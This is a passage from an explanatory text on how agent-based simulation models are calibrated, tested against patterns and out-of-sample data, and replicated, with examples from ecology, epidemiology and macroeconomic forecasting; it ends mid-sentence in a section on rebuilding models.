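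In *The Perils of Tweaking* (2013), the philosophers Brian Epstein and Patrick Forber accept that adjusting the parameters of individuals to fit aggregate data can be effective, but warn that it risks overfitting, which makes predictions worse. It also risks undermining the claim that the simulation explains the whole through its parts, since the 0.049 in the example no longer describes what happens when two people meet.

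Kennedy and O'Hagan's remedy is to estimate the structural error along with θ, usually as a smooth curve of unknown shape. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends this when the remaining mismatches form a smooth pattern, such as simulated cases that are too high for several weeks and then too low for several more. In one experiment, *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simpler model to data from a detailed one. The bias in one parameter grew as the two models diverged, but the estimated ranges stayed reasonable when the fit included a term for structural error.

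O'Hagan is less optimistic about the general case. For any value of θ, some curve will make the model match the data perfectly, so data alone cannot determine how much of a mismatch comes from θ and how much from structural error. In the machine example, adding the curve widened the range of estimates, but the range still missed 0.65. Results improved when he also specified that friction is zero when there is no effort and grows as effort increases. Predictions within the range of the data were good even without this knowledge, but those far outside it were unreliable. Untried interventions are nearly always outside that range, and few people know enough about what their model leaves out to describe how the omissions would affect its predictions there.

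### What a good fit justifies

A good fit shows that the model can reproduce the data with at least one setting of its parameters. This is informative because some models fail at every setting, and it is more informative when the model has few free parameters and the data have many features to match. Choi and Choi point out that agent-based models often have so many free parameters that they can fit a wide range of patterns, which makes them hard to refute. They also argue that a pattern used for calibration cannot serve again as independent validation, which requires data not used in the fitting.

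A good fit is a reason to take a short-term forecast seriously if conditions stay much the same, even if the parameters are wrong. It is much weaker evidence that the parameters are right, or that changing what they describe would have the predicted effect. For example, Zhang and colleagues calibrated Covasim to two cumulative curves, which contain little information about the separate effects of lockdown, testing and contact tracing.

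Modellers can reduce the problem by testing an intervention with every parameter setting that fits well, instead of only the best one. In the example with the two teams, a cap of eight contacts works in one model and fails in the other, but a cap of five would stop the epidemic in both. An official willing to impose the stricter cap would not need to know which team was right. Such testing protects against equifinality only among the settings the modellers try, and it does not protect against structural error, because every run lacks the same mechanisms.

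## Pattern-oriented modelling: many weak tests at once

Pattern-oriented modelling means building and testing a model against several observed patterns at once, at different levels of the system. Many wrong models can match any one pattern, but far fewer can match a varied set. The method comes from ecology. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presented it as a general strategy for agent-based models, which had no agreed framework for design and testing.

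### What counts as a pattern

Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues (2021), in *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*, describe a pattern as a characteristic, clearly identifiable structure in nature or in data from nature. A *strong* pattern clearly indicates the processes that produced it and is usually quantitative. A *weak* pattern is often qualitative, and many models can produce it. In an epidemic, "cases fall during school holidays" and "infections cluster in households" are weak patterns. Several weak patterns together can be as informative as one strong pattern.

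The patterns should come from every level that matters for the model's purpose. For an epidemic in a town, they might include how many people a teenager meets in a day, how often one sick person infects the rest of the household, and the epidemic curve for the whole town. Even a striking pattern at one level can have several possible causes. Populations of small mammals often rise and fall in cycles, but *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, which concerns a simulation of field voles, notes that the cycles alone are not usually enough to identify the mechanism. Modellers also need to know, for example, how the cycles change with the weather or the type of predator.

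Patterns help modellers decide what to put in a model, since infections cannot cluster in households if the model has no households. They also narrow the range of parameter values, because the modeller discards any that put the output outside the observed range for any pattern. This reduces equifinality if the patterns depend on the parameters in different ways. For a fair comparison, the modeller has to collect the simulated data the way the real data were collected, because a simulation records every infection but a health department counts only reported ones.

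Modellers can also use patterns to choose between rival rules for how the agents behave.

### Three rules for a simulated trout

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, simulated trout in a 184-metre stretch of a Californian stream. They divided the stream into cells, each with its own depth, water speed and food supply. Every day, each fish moves to the best cell within reach, and larger fish get the food first. Railsback and Harvey tested three definitions of "best":

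- *Growth*: the cell where the fish would grow most today.
- *Survival*: the cell where it is most likely to survive today's dangers, such as predators. This leaves out starvation, because one day's food makes almost no difference to it.
- *Expected maturity*: the cell with the highest product of three numbers, which are the chance of surviving the other dangers for 90 days, the chance of not starving in that time, and the fraction of adult size the fish would reach. The fish assumes that today's conditions will last.

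They took six patterns from published studies of real fish, decided beforehand what would count as a match, and ran the model with each rule.

| Pattern in real fish | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant fish holds the best spot, and the next takes over if it is removed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish move to the edges of the stream during a flood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
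| Young fish use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Yes | No | Yes |
| Young fish use shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | No | No | Yes |
| Fish accept more danger to get food when food is scarce | No | No | Yes |

The survival rule produced no hierarchy because all the fish crowded into the single safest cell. Under the growth rule, fish ignored predators. Both rules failed the last two tests because a change in temperature or food supply affects every cell in the same way, so the best cell stays the best. Under expected maturity, four of five fish moved when Railsback and Harvey cut the food by two-thirds. The four left a cell with a daily survival chance of 0.998 for one with a chance of 0.996 but more food. Over 90 days, this lowers their chance of surviving dangers other than starvation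 from about 84% to 70%, but staying would have put them at risk of starving.

The scoring still involved judgement. With predators present, fish following the expected maturity rule moved to shallower water, but the average speed of the water they used rose only from 20.5 to 21 centimetres a second. Railsback and Harvey counted this as a match, explaining that most of the shallow water in the original experiment was also fast, while their simulated stream had slow shallows too. The explanation is reasonable, but a stricter judge would have rejected this match and given the rule five out of six.

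The contest also shows that rules matching the same pattern can make very different predictions. The growth and expected-maturity rules both produced the hierarchy, but they led the dominant fish to choose different cells, with daily survival chances of 0.9962 and 0.9999 respectively. At those rates, half the fish would be dead after about six months in the first cell and about 19 years in the second. Anyone using the model to estimate how many fish survive would need to know which rule was right, which they could not learn from the hierarchy.

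### Matching a pattern for the right reason

Modellers can also match a pattern by writing it into the program. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's example of two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, which can multiply numbers even though most people do not multiply that way.

Gallagher and colleagues use the example of *self-thinning*. When many seedlings grow close together, some die as the others get bigger, so the average mass of a plant rises as the number of plants falls. One theory predicts that

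*m* ∝ *N*^(−4/3)

where *m* is the average mass and *N* is the number of plants per unit of ground. If half the plants die, the average mass of the survivors should end up about 2.5 times as large. A modeller could put this formula in the program and match the pattern perfectly, but the match would reveal nothing about how plants compete.

Lin, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Plant Interactions Alter the Predictions of Metabolic Scaling Theory*, instead simulated 8,100 plants as circles that grow and overlap. Plants compete for resources where their circles overlap, and die if they grow too slowly. When the larger plant took all the resources in the overlap, as tall plants do with light, the exponent came out close to −4/3. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model assumes that a circle's area is proportional to the plant's mass to the power 3/4. If the plants just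 fill the ground, each has an area proportional to 1/*N*, and therefore a mass proportional to *N* to the power −4/3.

When the simulated plants shared the overlap more equally, as roots tend to share water, average mass rose less steeply as plants died. Across all the conditions Lin and colleagues tried, the exponent ranged from −1.083 to −1.486, close to the range of −1.103 to −1.441 that other researchers had estimated from 1,266 forest plots in China. If the formula had been written into the model, the exponent would be −4/3 everywhere, including in dry places where that value is wrong.

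The same mistake is easy to make in a policy model. If a programmer writes a rule into an epidemic model that cuts infections by 30% whenever schools close, the simulations will show that closing schools reduces infections by 30%.

Reproducing one pattern is only one test of a model, even if the pattern arises from competition between plants. *Demography, dynamics and data* compares several forest models that reproduced the self-thinning slope but differed substantially in how many years their forests spent thinning.

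### How much five matches are worth

Suppose a wrong model has a 0.4 chance of matching each of five patterns. If the matches are independent, its chance of matching all five is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 0.01

or about 1%. Of 100 wrong models, about one would pass. Each test on its own is weak, but together they are as demanding as one strong pattern that only 1% of wrong models can match.

If the five patterns are one pattern measured five ways, a model that matches one will match them all, and about 40 of the 100 wrong models will still pass. Daily cases, weekly cases, total cases, hospital admissions and deaths could easily be close to a single pattern, because all of them largely follow the number of infections. Zhang and colleagues' two cumulative curves for the UK have the same weakness.

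Most real sets of patterns are partly redundant. In the trout study, every rule passed the flood test, so that test did not distinguish between them. The growth and survival rules failed the season and food tests for the same reason, so for those two rules the tests were nearly a single test. The six patterns therefore amounted to about four independent tests, which were still enough to reject two of the three rules.

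### When every pattern comes from before the change

The hardest case for the method is an intervention that nobody has tried. Suppose that in the small epidemic model everyone has 4 of their 10 daily contacts at school or work. A modeller builds two versions, which differ only in what people do if schools and workplaces close. In the first version, people stay at home and have 6 contacts a day. Each case causes 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. In the second, people replace half the lost contacts by seeing friends and neighbours, so they have 8 contacts a day. Each case causes 1.2 others, so the outbreak can still grow.

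While schools and workplaces are open, the program never uses the rule that differs between the two versions. With the same seed, both versions produce identical runs, so they match the same patterns. Adding more patterns from that period would not help distinguish them, however varied the patterns were.

The modeller needs patterns from times when something similar changed. The trout study is strong in this respect because nearly all of its patterns are responses to a change, such as a flood or a loss of food. Gallagher and colleagues similarly recommend checking that a model reproduces patterns under various conditions, including in both natural and managed ecosystems. For the town, a teachers' strike or a snowstorm might show how many of their lost contacts people replace. But people may behave differently when they are afraid of a disease, or when a closure lasts for months, so somebody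 still has to argue, on grounds other than the patterns, that the earlier event was similar enough.

### Who chooses the patterns

Modellers choose the patterns, so they can pick ones their model already matches, which could undo most of the benefit of testing against many patterns. Suppose a wrong model has a 0.4 chance of matching each of ten independent patterns. If the modeller tries all ten and reports only the matches, there is about a 37% chance of having at least five to report. Readers who see only five matches might think a wrong model had a 1% chance of matching them all.

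One safeguard is to fix the patterns and the criteria for a match before running the model, as Railsback and Harvey did. This safeguard is incomplete, because they took both the patterns and much of the model from published research on trout and related species, so they probably had some idea which patterns the model would match. Another safeguard is to hold back some patterns while building and calibrating the model. Gallagher and colleagues describe an elephant model whose builders estimated 11 unknown parameters from one population and then tested the model on other family groups. Even if a modeller adjusts a wrong model until it matches five patterns, it has only a 6% chance of matching three independent patterns that the modeller held back.

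Modellers can also put an assumption they know to be false into the model and run it again. If the false version matches as many patterns as the original, the tests are too easy. The result gives a rough estimate of how often wrong models pass, which was assumed to be 0.4 in the arithmetic above.

### When nobody can read the rule

Railsback and Harvey could explain each failure because they had written the rules themselves. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, point out that this is much harder when a language model makes the agents' decisions. The rule is in the model's numerical weights, where nobody can read it. A faulty account of how people decide can still produce plausible totals, and researchers have no direct way to find the fault.

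If simulated shoppers start to hoard food, as real ones have done, the language model may be reasoning about the risk of a shortage, or it may be reproducing accounts of panic buying from its training data. The second case is like writing the self-thinning formula into the forest model, except that nobody can find the formula by reading the code. Zhao and colleagues found that early studies with language-model agents often judged them by whether they seemed believable, but agents could seem believable in either case.

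Some of the method can still be used. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) compares candidate rules and registers the comparison's design. It also estimates the uncertainty in each rule's effect, because the effect depends on how the language model interprets the rule. Taillandier and colleagues propose replacing the language-model agents with simple ones that never interact but make each choice equally often. If the simple agents reproduce a pattern just as well, matching it is no evidence that the simulated conversations matter.

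Few modellers say that they use pattern-oriented modelling, even with ordinary agents. Gallagher and colleagues searched a publication database in June 2020 and found that explicit use of the method had not risen meaningfully in a decade, although the number of agent-based models had grown rapidly. They suggest that newcomers find it hard to identify useful patterns, and that some modellers use parts of the method without naming it. But unless a paper lists the patterns its authors tried and the criteria they set, readers cannot tell how many of those patterns the model failed to reproduce.

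## Predicting data the model has not seen

An out-of-sample test compares a model's output with data not used to build or calibrate it. A match is stronger evidence when the new data differ more from the old and when the modeller knew nothing about them beforehand. Statisticians call the problem of prior knowledge *leakage*.

### Four tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test uses *later data from the same place*. A modeller calibrates the small epidemic model to a town's cases from January to March and then checks it against April. Success suggests that the model will forecast well for a while if conditions stay the same. But if the model fails on April and the modeller changes it and tries again, they have started fitting it to April as well. Revised data can also leak later information into the test. Statistical offices correct their figures for years, so a test of forecasts from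 2010 may use numbers that nobody had then.

Data from *another place* show whether the model depends on peculiarities of the first town. Modellers usually have to recalibrate some parameters for the new town, and the more they recalibrate, the less the test shows. The same events may also have affected both towns. If one wave of infection hit both in the same month, a model tuned to the first town will probably do well in the second even if its mechanisms are wrong.

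A *forecast registered in advance* is stronger evidence than a test on old data because nobody knows the outcome yet. Tests on old data can't fully rule out hindsight, since the modellers knew what had happened when they chose their mechanisms. Registered forecasts can still mislead if a team publishes many and later advertises the best one, or publishes several scenarios and decides afterwards which applied.

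In the strongest test, the modeller predicts the size of *the effect of an intervention* that was not in the calibration data, then compares the prediction with the result of a trial or some other fair comparison. Of the four tests, only this one directly tests what an official needs to know before acting. Information leaks into the test if the modeller already knows the result, or has taken the effect from an earlier study and written it into the program. Ideally the modeller registers this prediction in advance too.

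The order is only a rough guide. Correctly forecasting a quiet month in advance may prove less than reproducing an old crisis.

### Forecasting national economies

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, tested a simulation of the Austrian economy against later Austrian data. The simulation has about 9 million people and 600,000 firms, according to Poledna and Kaniovski (2026) in *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-based model*. Poledna, Miess and colleagues set the model to match the economy in each of 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019. From each starting point, they ran 500 simulations covering up to three years, then compared the average results with the official figures.

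They did the same with four standard models. An AR model predicts each series, such as GDP, from its own last value. A VAR model predicts each of eight series from the last values of all eight, and a VECM also uses long-run relationships between them. A DSGE model is an equilibrium model, in which households and firms plan ahead and optimise. The table shows each model's typical error for GDP, in per cent, calculated from the differences that Poledna and colleagues report. (The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

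| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

Poledna and colleagues conclude that their model can compete with the standard ones. The table supports that, but it doesn't show that simulating 9 million people improves the GDP forecast. The agent-based model's error after three years is about half the VAR's, but so is the error of the AR model, which is a one-line formula. The differences between the agent-based and AR models were not statistically significant for GDP at any horizon. However, a decade contains only about three separate three-year periods, so the test could have detected only a large difference.

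The forecasts also used revised data. Austria's tables of trade between industries appear four or five years late, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. Poledna and colleagues acknowledge this and say they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy.

In another exercise, Poledna and colleagues gave the models the true later values of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's three-year error for GDP fell from 2.97% to 1.26%, and the AR model's fell to 1.44%. Much of the original error therefore came from events outside the model, such as changes in foreign demand. This is a useful check on the mechanisms, but a real forecaster does not know next year's exports. Accuracy also varied by industry. For real estate, the agent-based model's three-year error was nearly four times the VAR's, which Poledna and colleagues attribute to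 the way national accounts estimate rents. An official planning a housing policy would care more about that error than about the error for total GDP.

Central banks have since begun to use this kind of model. Hommes, He and colleagues (2025), in *CANVAS*, describe a Canadian version as one of the first that a central bank has used to support its projections. Poledna and Kaniovski show results in which its error in forecasting GDP three years ahead was a third smaller than a VAR's, while the error of the Bank of Canada's main equilibrium model was a third larger. Only the agent-based model's difference from the VAR was statistically significant. For household consumption one quarter ahead, both models had errors about 50% larger than the VAR's. The comparison leaves out the simple AR model, which was hard to beat in Austria.

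The Bank of Italy has written its own version of the program. In *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025) calibrated a model of this type to Italy and evaluated forecasts for both Italy and Austria. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports a version calibrated to 38 countries that forecast better than both the original model and an AR model. Success across 38 countries is better evidence than success in Austria alone, although the countries share many of the same booms and recessions. In *Agent-Based Modeling at Central Banks*, Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2026) call such models effective complementary tools with substantial room for improvement.

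*Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) reports that a model of the euro area predicts the start of the 2008 recession without any outside shock, in forecasts that begin from the end of 2006. Even an earlier version of the work, *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model*, dates from March 2023, when economists had already read a great deal about the causes of the crisis. Hommes and Poledna could keep all data after 2006 out of the calibration, but they chose the model's mechanisms knowing about the crisis. It would be much more convincing if the model forecast a recession before it happened.

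### Projecting COVID-19 in the United States

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub published its projections in advance, releasing 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. Each round combined projections from four to nine teams, some of which used agent-based models. The teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths 3 to 12 months ahead under four scenarios, such as high or low vaccine uptake. A scenario projection describes what would happen if certain conditions held, so it can differ from the actual outcome because the conditions did not hold or because the models were wrong.

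Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate model error from error caused by wrong scenario assumptions. They excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over, then picked the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. New variants made the assumptions wrong in 7 of the 14 rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

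In the remaining weeks, the combined projections did fairly well:

- Their 95% intervals contained the true number about 79% of the time. For the typical individual model, the figure was only about 41%.
- They scored 39% to 58% better than a model that assumed no change from current levels, on a measure that rewards narrow intervals containing the outcome.
- They correctly identified whether numbers were rising, flat or falling in 43% of cases, compared with 33% for random guessing. They caught only 24% of the increases, which are when hospitals most need a warning.

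Picking the closest scenarios afterwards is a form of leakage, and Howerton and colleagues say it may bias the evaluation in the projections' favour. But in 18 of 42 comparisons, the projections from the closest scenarios were not the best, which suggests that some projections were right for the wrong reasons.

Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation does not test whether the models correctly estimated the effect of any intervention, and that they lacked the data to check the scenarios' assumptions about restrictions. Yet officials used the projections to judge an intervention. Two rounds compared futures with different booster campaigns, and directly informed the September 2022 decision to recommend new boosters for a wide range of ages. That decision may well have been right, but the Hub's record of forecasting hospital admissions is only indirect evidence for it.

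### Why a good forecaster can give bad advice

Suppose a city charges a tax of €1 on each bottle of wine, and a neighbouring town has no such tax. The city's 10,000 households each buy 100 bottles a year, so the tax raises €1 million. A modeller writes the rule "each household buys 100 bottles in the city" and forecasts the revenue correctly for five years in a row. The city then asks what would happen if it raised the tax to €3, and the model predicts €3 million.

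Households can also buy their wine in the neighbouring town, but a year's worth of trips costs each of them between €150 and €350, with households spread evenly across that range. At €1 a bottle they would save €100 a year, so nobody goes. At €3 they would save €300, which is more than the trips cost for three-quarters of them. The remaining 2,500 households pay €3 on 100 bottles each, and the city collects €750,000, a quarter of the prediction and less than it collected before.

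The rule described what people did under the old tax, and the new tax gave them a reason to do something else. This is the *Lucas critique*, after the economist Robert Lucas, whose *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) made the argument against the forecasting models governments then used to compare policies. More years of accurate forecasts would not have helped the city, because a better model, in which households weigh the tax against the cost of the trips, would have made the same forecasts as long as the tax stayed at €1.

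Economists often respond by modelling people's goals and constraints, so that simulated people can work out a new best choice when the policy changes. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona count this as an advantage of equilibrium models, but warn that such models can misrepresent how real people decide. Many agent-based models use rules of thumb instead, which may be more realistic under the old policy but wrong under the new one. In the Austrian model, for example, households spend a fixed share of their expected income, which they predict from past growth and inflation. If the government announced a sales tax rise for next year, real households might hurry to buy cars before it took effect, but nothing in this rule would make the simulated households do the same.

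Fagiolo and colleagues describe a common sequence in economics: modellers show that a model reproduces past regularities, then use it to test policies. A policy's effects are easy to measure in the model because the modeller can run the same economy with and without a tax, for example. But a regularity that appears under one set of inputs may disappear under another, so accurate forecasts do not by themselves support a claim about what an intervention will do. A poor forecast does not refute such a claim either, because an unexpected variant could ruin a projection of hospital admissions even if the model was right about how many of them a booster would prevent.

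### Predicting what an intervention did

A rare test of an agent-based model against a real intervention comes from ecology. In 1999 a barrage across Cardiff Bay, in Wales, permanently flooded the mudflats where redshank, a wading bird, fed in winter. The displaced birds had to feed on mudflats that other birds already used. Goss-Custard and colleagues (2006), in *Test of a Behavior-Based Individual-Based Model*, simulated birds that choose where to feed, compete for prey and starve if they cannot find enough. They adjusted one parameter so that the model matched the death rate before the barrage, and then removed the lost mudflats from the simulation. The model predicted that winter mortality would rise by 3.65%, and the observed rise was 3.17%.

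The rise came from crowding and competition among the simulated birds and was not written into the model. These birds can also respond to a change nobody has seen before, because they look for the best available food instead of repeating what redshank did in the old bay. But the test covers only one species and one event, and a single number can match by luck. Goss-Custard and colleagues also published the test years after the barrage closed, so they did not make the prediction in advance.

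Economists have run a comparable test using data on real people, though their model was not agent-based. In the late 1990s Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. The government randomly chose which of 506 villages would start first, so researchers could measure the programme's effect by comparing those villages with the rest. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a model of parents' decisions using only data from before the programme began, then used it to predict the programme's effects. The predictions were close to the experimental results.

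No family in their data had received the subsidy. But a child who goes to school gives up the chance to earn a wage, and children's wages differed from place to place. Paying a family to send a child to school changes the choice in much the same way as lowering that wage, so Todd and Wolpin could estimate how parents would respond to the subsidy from how they responded to wages. In the wine example, the city could have learned something similar by studying how far people travel to save money on other goods.

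They also used the model to search for a better subsidy, and found a schedule that it predicted would increase schooling more for a similar cost. No village received that schedule, so the experiment supports the recommendation only indirectly. An AI system that searched thousands of schedules would have the same problem, and most of its candidates would be much further from anything anyone has tried.

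One of the closest agent-based cases since 2020 is a forecast of British GDP during the first COVID-19 lockdown. Pichler and colleagues made it in spring 2020, using a model that Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona class as data-driven and agent-based. They predicted that GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019, and the official figure was 22.1%. Because they made the forecast in real time, during a shock unlike anything in the historical data, it is stronger evidence than a good forecast for an ordinary year. But they forecast GDP under lockdown, not the lockdown's effect on GDP. Many people would have stayed away from shops and restaurants anyway, and we can't infer how many from the forecast's accuracy.

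### The outcome nobody observes

Claims about interventions can be tested in a *randomised trial*, even though Luo and colleagues are right that nobody can observe what the policy not chosen would have done in any single town. A lottery decides which towns receive the measure, and the others show roughly what would have happened without it. Suppose 20 of 40 towns, chosen by lot, close their schools, and the share of people infected normally varies between towns with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Chance alone will then typically make the two groups' averages differ by about 1.6 points. If one model predicts that closures reduce infections by 10 points and another predicts 3, the trial will almost certainly show which is closer, but it could not distinguish a prediction of 4 points from one of 3.

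Such trials can show that a model's predictions were wrong. In 2014, before the results of a large HIV trial in 21 communities in Zambia and South Africa were known, Cori and colleagues published predictions from a mathematical model of HIV transmission. They predicted that offering everyone a test and treating all infected people immediately would reduce new infections by more than 60% over three years if the programme met its targets. In 2019 Hayes and colleagues reported a reduction of 7%, with a margin of error that all but ruled out anything above 26%. The reduction was 30% in other communities that had the same testing but at first treated people according to national guidelines, consistent with the model's prediction of more than 25%. The guidelines changed during the trial, which made the two programmes very similar. The gap between the 7% and the 30% may therefore be partly chance,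 but the prediction of more than 60% still failed a fair test.

When a lottery isn't possible, researchers may be able to use a *natural experiment*, in which an accident, a legal boundary or a court ruling gives a measure to some people and not to similar others. They then have to argue that the two groups would otherwise have fared alike, which is harder to defend without a lottery. In a *staggered roll-out*, a government introduces a measure in different places at different times, and researchers compare the places that have it with those still waiting. If the order is random, as it was in PROGRESA, the roll-out is also a randomised trial. Many governments introduce programmes in stages anyway, so choosing the order by lot may take little extra effort.

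The same designs can test a whole decision rule, with some places following its recommendations and others continuing as before. Researchers have tried a few simulator-trained rules on real people and roads. Past experiments can also test simulated people, including those played by language models, provided the models were not trained on the results.

The effect measured in a trial can differ from the effect of a larger policy. If a country raised the wine tax in half of its towns, many shoppers would buy their wine in the other half. The trial would show a large loss of revenue, but a national tax would lose much less because most people would have no untaxed town nearby. Infections also spread between towns, so closing schools in one town can protect its neighbours and make the measured effect too small. A simulation that represents this movement can help turn the trial's result into a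 national estimate, but that estimate is a prediction that the trial has not tested.

For some measures, no comparison is available. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, and a plan for managing a river until 2100 will not have results for decades. In a new pandemic, officials may have to decide on a national lockdown before any country has tried one. Modellers can still test parts of the simulation, such as how many people obey a restriction or how many of their lost contacts they replace. The estimate of the overall effect then depends on the parts combining in the real country as they do in the model, which officials cannot test directly before they decide.

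## Replication and docking: do independently built models agree?

When officials can't compare a model's prediction with real outcomes, they can still check whether a second model produces the same result. People use "replication" loosely for several such checks, which provide very different amounts of evidence.

The easiest check is to *rerun the same code* on the same inputs. This confirms that the published numbers came from the program, but it can't reveal a mistake in the program. The faulty epidemic program described earlier, in which infected people recover at the start of the day, will give 1.2 new cases per case on every rerun. AI systems are already good at this check. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex, given the original data and code, reproduced a large share of the findings it tested from 54 papers. The test included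 only findings that people had already reproduced.

*Rebuilding a model* means writing a new program from the published description. A second programmer who read that people recover at the end of the day would get 1.5 new cases per case, and the two programmers would find the fault by tracing why their results differed.

*Docking* tests whether two separately built models can produce the same results under matched conditions. The models may have had different purposes, so the modellers usually have to change at least one of them before comparing them.

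*Model comparison* applies existing models, unchanged, to the same policy question, as the research groups comparing reopening plans did. Shi, Frantz and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* that agents following fixed procedures, agents played by language models, and a game-theoretic model produced strikingly different collective behaviour. Such a comparison shows how much the answer depends on the model, but the models usually differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

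### Docking Sugarscape with a model of culture

The political scientist Robert Axelrod built a simple model of how culture spreads across a square grid of villages. Each village has several cultural features, such as dress or language. In one version there are five features, each starting with one of 15 values at random. At every step, the program picks a village, one of its neighbours and one feature. If the two villages have the same value for that feature, the first village adopts the neighbour's value for another feature on which they differ. Similar neighbours therefore grow more alike, while neighbours with nothing in common never influence each other. The run ends when all neighbours are either identical or completely different. Axelrod then counted the regions that shared a culture. Surprisingly, the number of regions rose with grid size up to a point, then fell.

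Sugarscape, by Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell, has about 20,000 lines of code to Axelrod's 1,500. Its agents move around looking for sugar, trade, fight, have children and catch diseases, and culture is only one of many processes. *Aligning Simulation Models* (Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues, 1996) describes how the builders of the two models tried to make Sugarscape reproduce Axelrod's results. They stopped the agents moving, put one on every cell, limited their sight to their immediate neighbours and replaced Sugarscape's culture rule with Axelrod's.

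The researchers left one difference between the models because it seemed small. Axelrod's program picks a village at random each time, so one village can have several turns before another has any. Sugarscape goes through all the agents in random order before any gets a second turn.

Axtell and colleagues then made twelve comparisons. Nine used a 10 × 10 grid with different numbers of features and values, with ten runs of each model. The other three used grids of different sizes, with 40 runs of each. In eleven of the twelve, they could not distinguish the two models statistically. The exception was the 20 × 20 grid, where Axelrod's model averaged 16.25 regions and Sugarscape averaged 9.23.

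The comparison at each of the three grid sizes used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two models in the share of runs that ended with a given number of regions or fewer. With 40 runs of each model, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.304 only about 5% of the time. The gap was 0.225 on the 5 × 5 grid and 0.175 on the 10 × 10 grid, but 0.5 on the 20 × 20 grid.

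The cause was the order of turns. In a round of 400 random picks among 400 villages, about 37% of villages get no turn and about 26% get at least two. Axtell and colleagues had expected most to get one turn and only a few to get none or several. Sugarscape's more equal turns seem to have made the cultures converge further. Axtell changed the order in about ten minutes, the average on the 20 × 20 grid rose to 14.8, and all twelve comparisons passed. The whole exercise took Axelrod and Axtell about 60 hours between them.

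Once the models matched, Axtell and colleagues could restore Sugarscape's other features to see the effect of each. When they let 100 agents move, the average number of cultures fell from 21.3 to 1.1. The lasting diversity in Axelrod's model therefore depends heavily on agents staying in place.

### How close is close enough?

Axtell and colleagues distinguish three grades of agreement:

- *Numerical identity* means that the models produce exactly the same numbers. In five of the comparisons, every run of both models ended with a single region. Models that involve chance can rarely match this closely.
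- *Distributional equivalence* means that, over many runs, the two sets of results are statistically indistinguishable.
- *Relational equivalence* means that the results are related in the same way, for example that the number of regions rises and then falls as the grid grows. Sugarscape met this standard even before Axtell changed the order of turns.

The grade of equivalence a model needs depends on its purpose. Before the change, Sugarscape was good enough to support Axelrod's claim about large grids, but its count for the 20 × 20 grid was 43% too low. An official choosing between two measures with very different effects might need only relational equivalence. An official who will close schools only if doing so prevents at least 2,000 infections also needs the numbers to agree.

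Axtell and colleagues were uneasy about their own statistics. An ordinary test treats two models as the same unless there is enough evidence of a difference, so modellers who want to "show" equivalence can do very few runs. In their own data, with five features and ten values, Axelrod's model averaged 3.2 regions and the unadjusted Sugarscape 5.3, but with ten runs of each they could not rule out chance. If 40 runs had given the same averages and spreads, a standard t-test would have found a clear difference.

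They suggested an *equivalence test*, which reverses the burden of proof. The modeller first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The modeller then assumes that the models differ by more than this margin, and can claim equivalence only if the runs rule that out.

Suppose two versions of the small epidemic model average 5,800 and 5,850 infections in a town of 10,000. Infections vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 200, and the modeller has decided that a difference of up to 100 would not matter:

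| Runs of each version | 90% interval for the true difference | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −105 to 205 | No difference found | Equivalence not shown |
| 200 | 17 to 83 | Versions differ | Equivalent to within 100 |

With more runs, the versions go from passing the ordinary test to failing it, although the measured difference has not changed. On the equivalence test they go from failing to passing, which makes more sense because 200 runs are much better evidence that the difference is small. Simulation results often don't follow a bell curve, so Axtell and colleagues suggest estimating the interval by repeatedly resampling the runs. The modeller should choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

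### What people found when they rebuilt models

*Making Models Match* (Wilensky and Rand, 2007) describes rebuilding a model of ethnocentrism by Axelrod and Ross Hammond. Its agents come in four colours and can help their neighbours at a small cost to themselves. Over time, most come to help only their own colour. Wilensky wrote a first version during a talk by Axelrod, and it seemed to confirm the result. But when one of Axelrod's students compared the two programs, 69% of agents in the new one had the ethnocentric strategy, compared with 76% in the original.

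It took several attempts to find out why:

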